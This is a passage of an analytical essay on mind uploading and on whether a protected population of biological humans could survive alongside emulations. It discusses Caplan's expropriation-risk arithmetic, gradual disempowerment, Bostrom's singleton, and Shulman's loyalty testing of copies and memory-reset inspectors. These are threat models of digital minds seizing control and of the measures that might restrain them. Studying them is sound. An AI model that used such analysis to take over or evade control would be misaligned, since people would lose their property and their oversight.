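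Protection has failed where outsiders wanted the land or made contact. In the Brazilian state of Rondônia, ranchers and settlers killed nearly all of one small people before the government protected about 8,000 hectares of forest for the last survivor, who lived there alone until he died in 2022. In Peru, loggers made contact with the Nahua in 1984, and within a few years about half of the Nahua had died from diseases to which they had no resistance.

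Emulations would not carry measles, and a protected population of millions would be less fragile than a group of a few hundred. But the Brazilian case shows that a reserve can come too late, when the people in it are already too few for the group to survive. These peoples also provide little evidence about whether anyone would stay by choice, since the islanders have never received an offer of modern life that they could understand. A government could put its citizens in the same position only by hiding the existence of uploading from them.

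### Limits on leaving, and the people born inside

If the number of biological humans were falling, a government could pay people to stay biological or to have children before resorting to a ban on uploading. This would keep the choice free, but it would mostly influence people who needed the money, so the poor might end up providing insurance for everyone else.

A government could also set a minimum age for uploading, such as 50, with an exception for the dying. This would keep most people biological through the years when people usually have children, though it wouldn't make anyone have them. While people still age, most would lose little by waiting, because well over nine in ten young adults in rich countries live to 50 and could upload then. If uploading turned out to be death, the law would have given them decades of life. If people stopped aging, the law could still delay uploading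 until 50, but it could not stop them from leaving over the following centuries.

Only a limit on the number of departures would guarantee a minimum population. The law could apply it only when the population fell below some threshold, say 20 million, so most generations would never notice it. In a generation that did reach the threshold, some people would have to wait, and some might die before their turn. Like dying people under a ban on uploading, they would lose their chance of survival, in their case for the sake of a population they had asked to leave.

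The adults who first joined the protected population would have chosen it, but their children and all later generations would not. A defender of the hedge can say that nobody chooses the society they are born into, and that parents have always had children partly for other people's benefit, such as to work on the farm or to look after them in old age. Parfit's work suggests a further defence. These particular children would not have existed without the protected population, so a child with a good life can hardly complain of having been born into it.

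That defence covers only the decision to have the child. Once the child has grown up and wants to leave, a law against leaving harms a person who already exists and who, if uploading works, would have been better off without it. The hedge would then be coercive, however generous the intentions behind it. Allowing young adults to leave avoids this wrong, but the population could then fall below its minimum size if too few people in any generation find the life worth staying for.

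A right to leave also depends on what people are taught about their options. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice Douglas objected that the court should consider what the children wanted, since a child kept out of high school might never be able to become a pianist or an astronaut. A protected population that taught its children only the case against uploading would similarly narrow their choice. But if emulations of their grandparents could call regularly and describe how wonderful uploading was, the children would hear a very persuasive case for leaving, even though the emulations would sound just as happy if they felt nothing.

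## Whether the protection would survive competition

Even if enough people stayed biological, they would have to make a living alongside emulations that worked faster and for less money. They could die out without the emulations wishing them any harm, because they could no longer afford land or because nobody found them worth defending.

### Living on property after wages collapse

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) uses the example of a contract lawyer who has uploaded to explain how emulations would drive wages down. An investor offers to pay for a computer to run a copy of her. She may well agree if the copy could earn enough to repay the investor and still have a life she considers worth living. As long as lawyers earn more than that, making another copy is profitable. A few lawyers like her could fill the whole market, so a large share of all contract lawyers might be copies of one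 woman, and the wage would fall to roughly the least she would accept.

Her copies could accept wages too low for any human to live on. In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson says the wage for each job must fall to the cost of an emulation's hardware, plus its share of the cost of training, plus whatever extra it takes to make two productive emulations compete. If training a lawyer cost $1 million and a million copies split that cost, each copy's share would be $1.

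Hanson describes the resulting economy in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy. Emulations typically run at 1,000 times human speed, and most are copies of the best few hundred humans. They crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to biological humans, at least for a while. The humans all have to retire quickly, but as a group they are rich and rapidly get richer.

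Other kinds of artificial intelligence could have the same effect on wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives, as a guess, a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall that low within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. The post doesn't predict that people would starve, since they might live on dividends, welfare or charity.

People can live on dividends only if they own assets. Hanson calculates that most people would gain from the change if they held a mixture of every kind of wealth, including shares in the firms that lend money to emulations. They would lose their wages but receive part of the emulations' wages as loan repayments. A house alone would be a poor substitute for this mixture, and he criticises tax laws that encourage people to put most of their savings into one. He advises people to buy a wide range of assets while their labour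 is still worth something, perhaps by selling a fraction of their future wages.

*The Age of Em* assumes that the economy doubles every month. If investments grew as fast, $1,000 would become about $4.1 million in a year. In a 2016 criticism of the book on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the economy's present annual growth rate. If he is right, small savings would not support anyone. At either rate, people with no savings would still have nothing. They would include many of the world's workers, and retired people whose pensions come from taxes on wages. They would need help from relatives, charities or the state.

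The protected population would probably start out poorer than Hanson's humans, who are rich because humans originally owned everything and most of them stay human, while emulations multiply from a few hundred originals. Under the hedge, 99% of people might upload, and they would presumably keep their savings. The remaining 1% would then start with about 1% of the wealth, or less if rich people were keener to upload, as the survey of Americans suggests. The hedge would therefore need an endowment, best collected before people uploaded, while they could still imagine staying human.

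### Why emulations might leave the property alone

Hanson calls it a reasonable hope that biological humans would become the retirees of the new economy. In the passage Caplan quotes, he points out that we don't kill today's retired people and take their belongings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because we know and love many of them. Emulations expect to retire too. After perhaps a century of experience, which takes about five weeks at 1,000 times human speed, they can no longer compete and have to move to slower hardware. If a law allowed the young to rob slow, unproductive humans, retired emulations would have reason to fear being robbed next.

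A group that could seize power also has to agree on who belongs to it. Hanson asks why short people don't kill all the tall people. They might succeed, but blond people might be the next victims, and many short people have tall friends. He notes that violence is more common between groups that live apart and have different cultures, so he recommends letting emulations live, work, borrow and lend among ordinary people. He warns against banishing them to space or taxing them especially heavily.

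That advice is hard to combine with the hedge. Moravec would send the converts to space, and Tegmark's human-only zones keep machines out. A protected population also has to be able to live without emulations and form its own opinions about them. But the more independent it became, the fewer emulations would lose a friend, customer or tenant if it disappeared. A reasonable compromise would be for the biological humans to share courts and banks with the emulations but keep separate farms, clinics and schools. They could then survive if the shared institutions collapsed, but would still be in danger if those institutions turned against them.

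Hanson doesn't promise that the arrangement would last. In an exchange on Econlib, he told Caplan that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He expects the era of emulations to take only a year or two by the human calendar, and says he doesn't know what would follow. That is a long time to an emulation that experiences a thousand years in each calendar year, but the protected population has to raise children and grandchildren. The period Hanson's hope covers would end before a baby born at its start reached school age.

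### Caplan's calculation

The speed of emulations could be a danger in itself. Caplan imagines that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. Because emulations live through millennia in a single human year, he puts the risk at around 40% a year. That figure implies about 100 generations a year. If the risk per generation is *h*, and each generation's risk is independent of the others, the chance that someone takes the property within *n* generations is

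1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

With *h* = 0.005 and *n* = 100, the result is 39%. The next table extends the calculation to lower risks and longer periods.

| Risk per generation | After 1 human year | After 10 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 99% | almost certain |
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% | almost certain |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% |

Reducing the risk tenfold protects humans for only about ten times as long. Keeping the total risk below 10% for a thousand years, which is not long for a population meant to preserve humanity, would require a risk of about one in a million per generation. No government has ever had reason to claim that its property laws were that secure.

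The 39% depends on what counts as a generation. It assumes 100 generations in a human year, which at Hanson's typical speed would last ten subjective years each. With 25-year generations, there would be 40 a year, and the risk would be 18%. If a generation were a full working career of a century, there would be ten a year, and the risk would be 5%. None of these lengths is obviously right for beings who create adult copies instead of raising children.

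Some causes of conflict would also develop on a human timescale. Emulations could plan a coup in an afternoon, but they might still have to wait for factories to build the weapons. Any quarrels that biological humans provoked would arise at human speed. The risk from such slow events should be counted per human year, and Caplan's method would exaggerate it.

He also assumes that the risk stays constant, but in a later post on Econlib he says it would probably rise, because within a few generations emulations would develop a separate identity and their own social networks. By then, humans would contribute nothing to the economy while owning most of it. If the risk began at only 0.05% but grew by 5% with each generation, the cumulative risk would reach 73% after a hundred generations. But the first few generations might be the most dangerous, before the new laws had become customary. If the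 risk began at 0.5% and fell by 5% with each generation, the cumulative risk would never exceed 10%.

The assumption of independence is even more doubtful, because most emulations would be copies of the same few hundred people. If those people were trustworthy, their copies might well leave human property alone for a thousand generations, and if they weren't, their copies would take it early on. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the emulations would never rob anyone, and a 10% chance that the risk of their doing so is 5% per generation. The average risk in the first generation is still 0.5%, but the risk over a hundred generations is about 10%, instead of the 39% implied by independence. The outcome would then depend largely on who was copied.

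Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic in his reply to Caplan, who complained that he had still not been told where it went wrong. But Caplan doesn't expect the massacre either. He thinks employers would copy humble workaholics who do as they are told, and that these emulations would pose no serious threat. Humans would then be much safer, but their safety would depend on a vast population of obedient workers, which is an ugly arrangement if the workers are conscious.

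### Losing influence without losing property

Biological humans might keep legal title to everything and still lose the power to defend it. Caplan says that humans who owned most of the world would ultimately be in charge of it, even if they did none of the work. When a reader suggested that humans would control emulations from the beginning, Hanson replied that control isn't always easy and asked how much control stockholders really have over public firms today.

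Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a general reason to share Hanson's doubt. They write about artificial intelligence of any kind, and argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on machines has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losing political influence then makes it harder for people to protect their economic position, and vice versa. Humans could lose control of their future in this way without any machine planning it.

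The economic part of this argument applies to emulations almost unchanged. A government that collected nearly all its revenue from emulations and recruited its police from them would have little to fear from a few million biological humans, who could neither strike nor withhold much tax. It might keep respecting their land rights for a long time out of habit, but it would have less reason to hesitate whenever a power station needed the land.

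The argument applies less well to culture, because a world governed by emulations might remain recognisably human for some time after biological humans had lost their influence over it. That would not reassure someone who fears that emulations would not be conscious.

### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how competition could remove consciousness from the world even if the first emulations had it. People upload and make many copies of themselves, and engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An emulation might stop doing its own arithmetic because a specialised firm does it better, then buy its language skills from another firm, and finally hire an "executive-module" to run its life. Emulations that insisted on keeping a whole mind would be less efficient, and rivals would gradually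 displace them. The resulting society could be immensely rich and intelligent but contain no conscious beings.

Bostrom doesn't predict this. Mental skills might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, and he claims only that we have no strong reason to expect that. He also describes a milder scenario in which workers remain conscious but drudgery crowds out love, humour and play.

The "mindless outsourcers" scenario gives the hedge another purpose. People could be right that the first emulations were conscious but wrong to think the same of their descendants a thousand subjective years later. A biological human who lets a machine do all her sums still has a whole brain, so a protected population would also be insurance against this gradual loss of consciousness. But the same competition would make it harder for that population to keep the land and energy it needed.

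Bostrom distinguishes two ways one group can outcompete another. In one, the losing group runs out of resources and dies out. In the other, it survives, perhaps in the same numbers or greater, but its share of the total population and wealth keeps shrinking. He regards both as disasters, because even in the second, the winners use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

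The hedge fails completely only if biological humans go extinct. If their share of wealth fell from 1% to 0.0001% while the economy grew a millionfold, they would be a hundred times as rich as before and could preserve conscious humanity at least as well. Someone who thinks it was bad for emulations to take over the rest of the world would still see a loss, but that loss would come from letting emulations multiply rather than from a failure to protect humans.

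However, a shrinking share can seriously weaken one version of the hedge. In the earlier worked example, some people would value a small surviving population mainly because it might grow into a large civilisation again. If unconscious emulations had already claimed the rest of the solar system and the nearest stars, the survivors would have nowhere to expand. They would still live on their reserve, which would be far better than extinction but much less than these people had hoped to insure.

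A shrinking share of wealth can also lead to extinction, because biological humans need farmland, water and a tolerable climate, and the supply of these doesn't grow with the economy. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the emulations' energy use doubled every month from our present level, it would exceed the absorbed sunlight in about 13 months, and the waste heat would make the surface uninhabitable before then. The economy might grow without using so much energy, and emulations might move their computers into space. But owning farmland would do little to keep biological humans alive if nobody limited the waste heat, so protection would have to cover the climate as well as the land.

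### Why a free market would provide too little protection

People who valued a biological population could spend their own money on it. Bostrom considers a similar suggestion about "eudaemonic" agents, his term for those who keep both consciousness and an interest in things besides work. He gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect these agents, and all three apply to biological humans.

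Theft is one way wealth could pass to the most efficient agents. Powerful, efficient agents might rob the others openly, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. English monasteries had held land for centuries when Henry VIII took it in the 1530s, much of it through Acts of Parliament. The monks were rich and had little means of defending themselves, and many influential people wanted their land. Biological humans living on investments would be in much the same position. Less productive groups can steal too, but they are usually worse at it, so Bostrom expects theft to move wealth to the efficient on balance.

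The protection might also fail because values drift. A group that wants to preserve a way of life must pass on its preferences almost unchanged, or gain a convert for everyone it loses. This is difficult for biological humans, since they can leave by destructive uploading and nobody can come back. The emulations' values could drift too. A generation that remembered human bodies might be willing to pay to protect people who still had them, but later copies might question the expense.

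Bostrom's remaining reason is free riding. A million people might all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each sees that a single contribution makes no noticeable difference and spends the money on something else. Free riding would make people reluctant both to pay for a protected population and to belong to one. Someone could want biological humanity to continue and still upload, because one person's choice wouldn't affect whether it did.

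### Taxes, subsidies and a singleton

Bostrom prefers to change the rules of competition by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the minds worth preserving. A tax would keep outsourcing in use where it was most productive, whereas a ban would sacrifice all its benefits. He rejects trying to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Even if engineers checked every copy for errors, some of the original people are already willing to copy themselves without limit and give up their leisure, and their copies would multiply.

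The equivalent for the hedge would be a tax on emulations' work or on making copies, with the proceeds going to biological humans. Hanson thinks taxing emulations is better than forbidding them, if voters force politicians to act. He points out that such a tax would take from the poor to support the relatively rich, because each copy would have a very low income.

A country could not keep up an expensive subsidy for long if its rivals paid nothing. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one economy doubles every 30 days while the other takes 33 days because the country protects its humans. After a year, the protecting country's economy would be less than half the size of its rival's. After ten years, if growth could continue that long, it would be smaller by a factor of about 2,000, and the rival would be able to end the protection if it chose.

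Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how the rival could gain such an advantage. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Its managers could save a worker's mind at the moment of peak alertness, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. They could also try thousands of ways of teaching the same person, keep the best result and delete the rest. Workers who cared about their own survival would refuse, and could lose their livelihoods to those who accepted.

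Superorganisms would also be frightening enemies because they could accept losses that would deter ordinary people. Shulman imagines a war in which an attacker could wipe out the other side but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. A superorganism could treat those losses as routine because it could replace its dead from saved copies. Biological humans killed nearby could not be replaced this way.

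Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this kind of competition. "Singleton" is his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the top, able to enforce basic rules everywhere. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a lasting alliance of leading powers or a very powerful machine, and it might interfere very little in daily life. Because it would have no rivals, it could protect people who were not productive without being outcompeted.

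That conclusion is too strong if protection takes few resources. If supporting biological humans took only 0.01% of what a country would otherwise reinvest, its economy would be less than 1% smaller than its rival's after ten years of monthly doubling. A rival could hardly conquer it with so small an advantage. Countries might therefore keep a small protected population without a singleton, as rich countries maintain national parks. They would still need some agreement on common problems such as waste heat, and some defence against rivals that had grown faster for other reasons.

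A reply to Bostrom on the blog Bayesian Investor is also fairly optimistic about global agreements that require little sacrifice. The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals worked well, while agreements on carbon emissions, nuclear weapons and steroids in sport have had mixed results. Success seems to require broad agreement about what to protect and how to measure it, and easy ways to catch violators. A world that could tolerate some violations might wait until the offenders made up 1% or 2% of the population and then suppress them.

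But the author sees an exception if uploading itself destroys what we value. Emulations would then multiply so much faster than biological humans that waiting until they reached 1% would be too late, so enforcement would have to be early and "draconian". The author doesn't worry much about this, because they expect the first emulations to have whatever matters. People who are less sure, for whom the hedge is meant, would have to set up the protection before emulations became numerous.

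A singleton would bring dangers of its own. Bostrom admits that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Shulman shows how emulations would make that easier. A government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal person, and replace each copy before its opinions changed. Each resident might have one such official watching them. These officials could enforce either a liberal constitution or a tyranny.

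Shulman's technique could also support agreements between separate countries, without a single world government. Two mutually suspicious countries could inspect each other with mixed teams of emulations, then restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they remembered no secrets. Such teams could patrol a human reserve and report anyone who seized its land. Biological guards could not offer the same assurance, since nobody can make them forget what they saw.

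A singleton could also undermine the hedge. The hedge is meant to keep one mistaken opinion from deciding everyone's fate, but a singleton gives its rulers great power to act on their own opinion. Bostrom's singleton would protect conscious minds whatever they are made of. If its rulers were wrongly convinced that emulations were conscious, they might see no reason to favour biological humans. A rule protecting those humans would have to mention biology explicitly and bind even rulers who thought it unnecessary.

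### Whether the two groups could keep an agreement

Agar expects any agreement between biological humans and uploads to fail. He quotes Francis Fukuyama, who asks what will happen to political rights once we can breed some people "with saddles on their backs" and others with boots and spurs. Fukuyama thinks liberal democracy depends on citizens being roughly equal in fact. Agar allows that an agreement might hold if the gap between the groups stayed moderate and constant, but he expects uploads' powers to grow exponentially while humans' powers stay nearly the same.

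Kurzweil forecasts exponential growth in intelligence, which emulations of ordinary intelligence might never achieve. But their speed and numbers alone would give them an enormous advantage, so the protection would depend more on whether the strong keep their promises to the weak. Strong people sometimes do. Adults don't usually rob their elderly parents, and India protects the people of North Sentinel Island, who couldn't defend themselves against its navy. In both cases the stronger side either feels an obligation or has little to gain by breaking it.

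James Hughes, a sociologist, hopes that law and democratic politics could create such an obligation. Under Hughes's "democratic transhumanism", as Agar describes it, society would treat all persons equally, however much their abilities differed. In Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hughes objects to making people's security depend on their investments. He wants a guaranteed basic income and redistribution from wealthy humans and uploads to the majority. If the economy began doubling every couple of weeks, he would also want strong regulation to slow it down.

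Redistribution might not favour biological humans. Hanson asks Hughes who would pay and who would receive. Humans living on investments would have much higher incomes than most emulations, so a consistent egalitarian might take from the humans and give to the emulations. Hughes could appeal to the humans' greater needs, but the emulations would be the great majority and would have most of the votes.

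His proposal to slow things down is more promising. If a law kept emulations to human speed, a thousand years of their politics would take a thousand human years instead of one. At Caplan's 0.5% risk per 25-year generation, the 18% chance of losing everything would be spread over a millennium instead of a year. Humans would also have time to notice a threat and respond. But a speed limit would be very expensive for any country that obeyed it alone, so unlike a small subsidy, it would probably require a singleton, or at least an agreement among all the major powers.

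Under Shulman and Bostrom's proposal, a supermajority of digital minds would want to uphold the arrangement and would design each later generation to want the same. This would directly address drifting values. It wouldn't depend on the digital minds being conscious, because a machine that felt nothing could defend a border just as well.

Editing emulations to make them loyal would be objectionable, but it may be less necessary than it seems. If most emulations were copies of a few hundred people, the choice of those people would matter more than any later law. Shulman recommends shaping the character of early emulations through selection and testing. Examiners could put copies of a candidate through staged temptations, such as a chance to seize human land unseen, and authorise copying only for people whose copies behaved well. Employers would prefer to select for productivity, so the authorities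 would have to control who was copied from the beginning. They might also have to delete copies regularly before their loyalties changed, which would be hard to justify if each copy were a person who wanted to live.

Even kind guardians could end the hedge. An emulation who believed that uploading saves lives would watch biological humans grow old and die, and might decide that the most loving thing was to upload them. If the emulation were wrong, uploading would kill them. The agreement would therefore have to protect the humans' right to refuse help, including uploading.

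## Whether later evidence could correct a wrong verdict

A protected population could survive even if no one noticed that the verdict was wrong. Its members would go on having experiences and raising children, which is the hedge's insurance value. Its option value, the chance to correct the mistake, is harder to obtain because someone has to find evidence that would look different if uploading were death, enough people have to believe it, and there has to be something left to save when they do.

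A society with millions of emulations could at least examine them, which nobody can do today. How much it would learn depends on whether conscious and unconscious emulations would differ in any way it could observe.

### Asking the emulations

Agar quotes Kurzweil's forecast that machine minds will make people laugh and cry, convince them that the machines are conscious, and "get mad" at anyone who disagrees. Agar replies that Searle would expect the same behaviour from machines that understand nothing.

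If someone doubts that you are conscious, you turn your attention inward, find that you are having experiences, and protest. An emulation copies the causes of your behaviour, so it would go through the machine equivalent of each step and protest just as sincerely, whether or not it felt anything. Its testimony is therefore very weak evidence that it is conscious.

An emulation that behaved convincingly like a person would be evidence against one kind of doubt about uploading. Chalmers notes that neurons might do something that no computer can calculate. If consciousness depended on such a process, and the process affected what people said, emulations would visibly fail to behave like people. But convincing behaviour would give Searle no reason to change his mind, because he already accepts that a computer in a robot might match human behaviour perfectly.

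*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes a stricter interview for artificial intelligence, proposed by the philosopher Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner. Examiners keep a machine away from the internet and from human talk about consciousness, then ask it about ideas such as swapping bodies or surviving the deletion of its program. If the machine grasps these ideas easily, it might be drawing on its own experience. The test would be useless for an emulation, because it would remember a lifetime of films, sermons and conversations about the soul.

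### Replacing part of a living brain

Another approach is to replace part of a person's brain and ask them what changed. Agar imagines surgeons who replace the parts that do arithmetic with an implant that calculates in a similar way, keeping the original parts intact so that they can put them back. The surgeons then ask the patient to multiply 5 by 5. If the patient noticed a gap in their experience, that would be evidence against machine consciousness.

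Agar doubts that the patient would notice anything, even if Searle is right. There may be no distinct experience of multiplying, only the experience of having the answer and getting ready to say it. Even a patient who added the fives one at a time, and was aware of reaching 10, 15 and 20, might not notice, because an implant could do the sums without any experience and send each total to the parts of the brain that were still conscious.

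Surgeons could choose a part with more vivid experience, such as the visual cortex, and return it after a week so that the patient could compare. But the patient would rely on memories formed from the implant's signals. If those signals matched the ones the original tissue would have sent, someone who had experienced no colours for a week would remember a week of ordinary colours. Agar compares the danger to Alzheimer's disease, whose sufferers tend to discover a loss only when they fail at something they used to do, but patients with good implants would have no such failures to alert them.

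Chalmers extends gradual replacement to the whole brain and concludes that consciousness would neither vanish suddenly nor fade. If replacing one component seemed to cause a sudden loss, he would divide that component into ten smaller ones, replace them in turn, and keep dividing until the loss was either gradual or due to one tiny part. He thinks his "dancing qualia" extension of the argument strongly suggests that the experiences would also keep the same character.

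Actually replacing the parts would add very little to the argument, since the person would report the same experience whatever happened. The main objection is that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients whose visual cortex has been destroyed insist that they can see. Other people discover the mistake because these patients bump into furniture, but a patient with perfect replacement parts would avoid the furniture, so their behavior wouldn't reveal a mistake.

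### The chip test

Schneider would use gradual replacement as a safety check. In Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she warns that if microchips cannot support consciousness, people who replace parts of their brains with them could diminish or end their lives as conscious beings. In Big Think's *Artificial You*, she introduces the chip test with the example of a person about to replace a part of the brain that underlies conscious experience.

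In Schneider's test, as Udell and Schwitzgebel explain it, doctors temporarily suppress a small region of the patient's brain and have a chip take over that region's work while the patient introspects. If the patient reports that something is missing, the doctors stop. One such failure would prove little, since the chip might be badly made, but persistent failure despite good engineering would count against the idea that silicon can support consciousness. If the doctors replace the whole brain and the patient never notices a loss, Schneider would conclude that the chips support consciousness.

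Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test has an "audience problem". Anyone who would believe a person made entirely of chips doesn't need the test, and anyone who wouldn't must explain why they would believe the same words from someone who was nine-tenths chips. Suppose a chip replaces a region that produces the feeling of thirst. When the part of the brain that monitors feelings sends a query, the chip returns the same signal the tissue would have, and the patient sincerely reports being thirsty.

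The test fails even if, as some philosophers think, genuine introspection cannot be wrong about experience, because a sceptic can doubt whether the patient is still introspecting at all.

Udell and Schwitzgebel do see a more modest use for the chip test. Gradual replacement might reveal that the chips were organised differently from the brain in a way that outsiders could not see, and certain theories make such differences important. The test could therefore expose a poor emulation, but a clean result would give someone who thinks consciousness requires living neurons no new reason to believe the emulation is conscious.

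### The testing of theories

Without a test that satisfies everyone, people would need a well-supported theory of what makes something conscious. Scientists have begun to compare theories through adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory.

The best-known of these compared two theories that disagree about emulations. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central part. An accurate emulation would have such a workspace. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, and in humans it probably arises mainly towards the back of the cortex. This power depends on the physical machine, so the theory's supporters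 deny that an ordinary computer could be conscious, whatever program it ran.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, in which 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Researchers committed to neither theory recorded the participants' brain activity, using magnetic resonance imaging for 120 people, magnetic sensors outside the head for 102, and electrodes inside the skull for 34 patients with epilepsy.

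Some of each theory's predictions held. Some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, as integrated information theory predicts. The theory also requires these areas to stay synchronised, and they did not. The prefrontal cortex carried information about whether people were seeing a face or an object, as workspace theory predicts, but not about which face or object it was. Workspace theory also predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appears and another when it vanishes. In the planned analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and left readers to weigh the evidence.

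Even a clear win for one theory would have told us little about emulations. The experiment tested the theories' predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, because their mathematical or computational core is difficult to test directly. It also studied only living brains, and an accurate emulation would show the same pattern of activity in the front or back of its simulated cortex. Finding the right pattern in people therefore cannot show whether it has to occur in neurons.

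Collaborations of this kind also take years, are expensive and cover only a few of more than two dozen theories, as *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out. Supporters can also revise a theory after a bad result. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that rival theories often make predictions about the same measurements, so one experiment can challenge several of them without distinguishing between them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from the INTREPID collaboration, adds that an experiment for which every theory must make a prediction may test something peripheral to all of them.

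Better experiments are planned. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* proposes stimulating the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and silencing that of mice, which would show whether the region affects consciousness and not merely whether it is active. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of a more distinctive prediction of integrated information theory, that differences in the brain's connections can distort perceived space even where neurons are silent. Confirming that prediction would give real support to the theory, which denies that ordinary computers can be conscious.

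Many researchers are not optimistic about a quick answer. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, call the biophysical basis of consciousness a substantial challenge for this century, and The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) describes the field as at an impasse. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports on a paper in which two senior researchers, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, conclude that the grand theories have not proved their worth.

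In a *Nature* article quoted in *Unconscious by default* (Fleming 2026), Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi nevertheless take the evidence to suggest that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, and they want researchers to treat that as the default. They argue that what a system is made of matters, which would count against emulations too. Fleming objects that they define intelligence so broadly that it includes any capacity cognitive scientists could measure. If he is right, it is hard to see what an emulation could do that would count as evidence against their default.

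### How far a result should move opinion

Evidence should change people's minds only if it is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if emulations lack experience ÷ chance of it if they have experience).

Suppose the chance that emulations lack experience is 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4. Emulations would say they were conscious whether or not they had experience, so their testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Replacing a person's neurons with chips and finding no change in their reports also leaves the odds unchanged for anyone who expects perfect chips to produce identical reports with or without experience.

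Suppose scientists had a test that flagged 90% of unconscious emulations and wrongly flagged 30% of conscious ones. If they tested one emulation and the test flagged it, the odds would triple and the probability would rise to about 0.43. If the test cleared it, the probability would fall to about 0.03.

These results would change some decisions. At a 0.2 probability that uploading is death, life as an upload had to be 25% better to justify uploading. A bad result would raise that threshold to 75%, and a good one would lower it to about 4%, so an ageless person might well change their mind. Someone with forty years left who expected an upload's life to be 25 times as good as the rest of their own would upload after either result.

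The 90% and the 30% are difficult to measure. Doctors can measure the errors of a pregnancy test because they later learn who was pregnant. To measure the errors of a consciousness test for emulations, scientists would need to know already that some emulations were conscious and others were not, and if they could tell that, they would have little need for the test.

Testing many emulations would not solve this problem. Suppose scientists test a thousand and the test flags 300 as not conscious. They should expect this result if all the emulations are conscious and the test wrongly flags 30% of them. They should also expect it if none is conscious and the test detects only 30% of failures.

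They could calibrate the test on people who were awake and people under deep anaesthesia, where researchers agree fairly well about who is conscious. The error rates might then be accurate for brains. Applying them to computers assumes that the same signs indicate consciousness there, which biological theorists deny. Suppose there is an even chance that the test works as described and an even chance that it flags 30% of emulations whether or not they are conscious. A bad result then raises the probability only to 0.33, and a good result lowers it only to about 0.13.

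### Why identity is harder to test

Even a perfect test for consciousness would not detect an identity failure. A conscious emulation would remember the original's childhood, recognise the original's husband and believe that it had woken up after the scan, whether the person had survived or had died and left a successor. Suppose the 0.2 chance of death consists of a 0.1 chance that the emulation is not conscious and a 0.1 chance that it is conscious but is not the same person. If a perfect test found emulations to be conscious, there would still be about a 0.11 chance that uploading kills.

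Chalmers thinks that two systems with the same organisation have the same kinds of experience, but not that this makes them the same person. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would share all his conscious states, but if Chalmers were killed, he would not survive as the twin. Wiley and Koene call it a purely metaphysical dispute whether gradual replacement and scanning differ in preserving identity. No scan of the resulting brains could settle it, because the scans would be the same after either procedure.

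People could still change their minds through argument. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which Chalmers cites, 38% of philosophers favoured survival in the teletransporter and 31% favoured death. By the 2020 survey death was ahead. The two surveys polled different groups, so the change may partly reflect who answered. But nobody had built a teletransporter in the meantime, so if opinion did shift, it shifted without an observation. A later shift on uploading could be just as real, though people would have less reason to be confident that it was a correction. (If there is no fact about who survived, there is nothing for either evidence or argument to discover.)

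### What people could still undo

If people came to believe that uploading had failed, what they could do about it would depend on what they had kept and which failure they had discovered.

| What people kept | Emulations have no experience | Emulations are new people |
|---|---|---|
| The living original | The original is still alive | The original is still alive, alongside a second person |
| The whole brain, preserved | Doctors might one day revive the person | Doctors might one day revive the person |
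| Only the scan and the emulation | A living brain built from the scan might restore the person | The person is dead |
| A protected population | Conscious humanity continues | Human families and bodily life continue |

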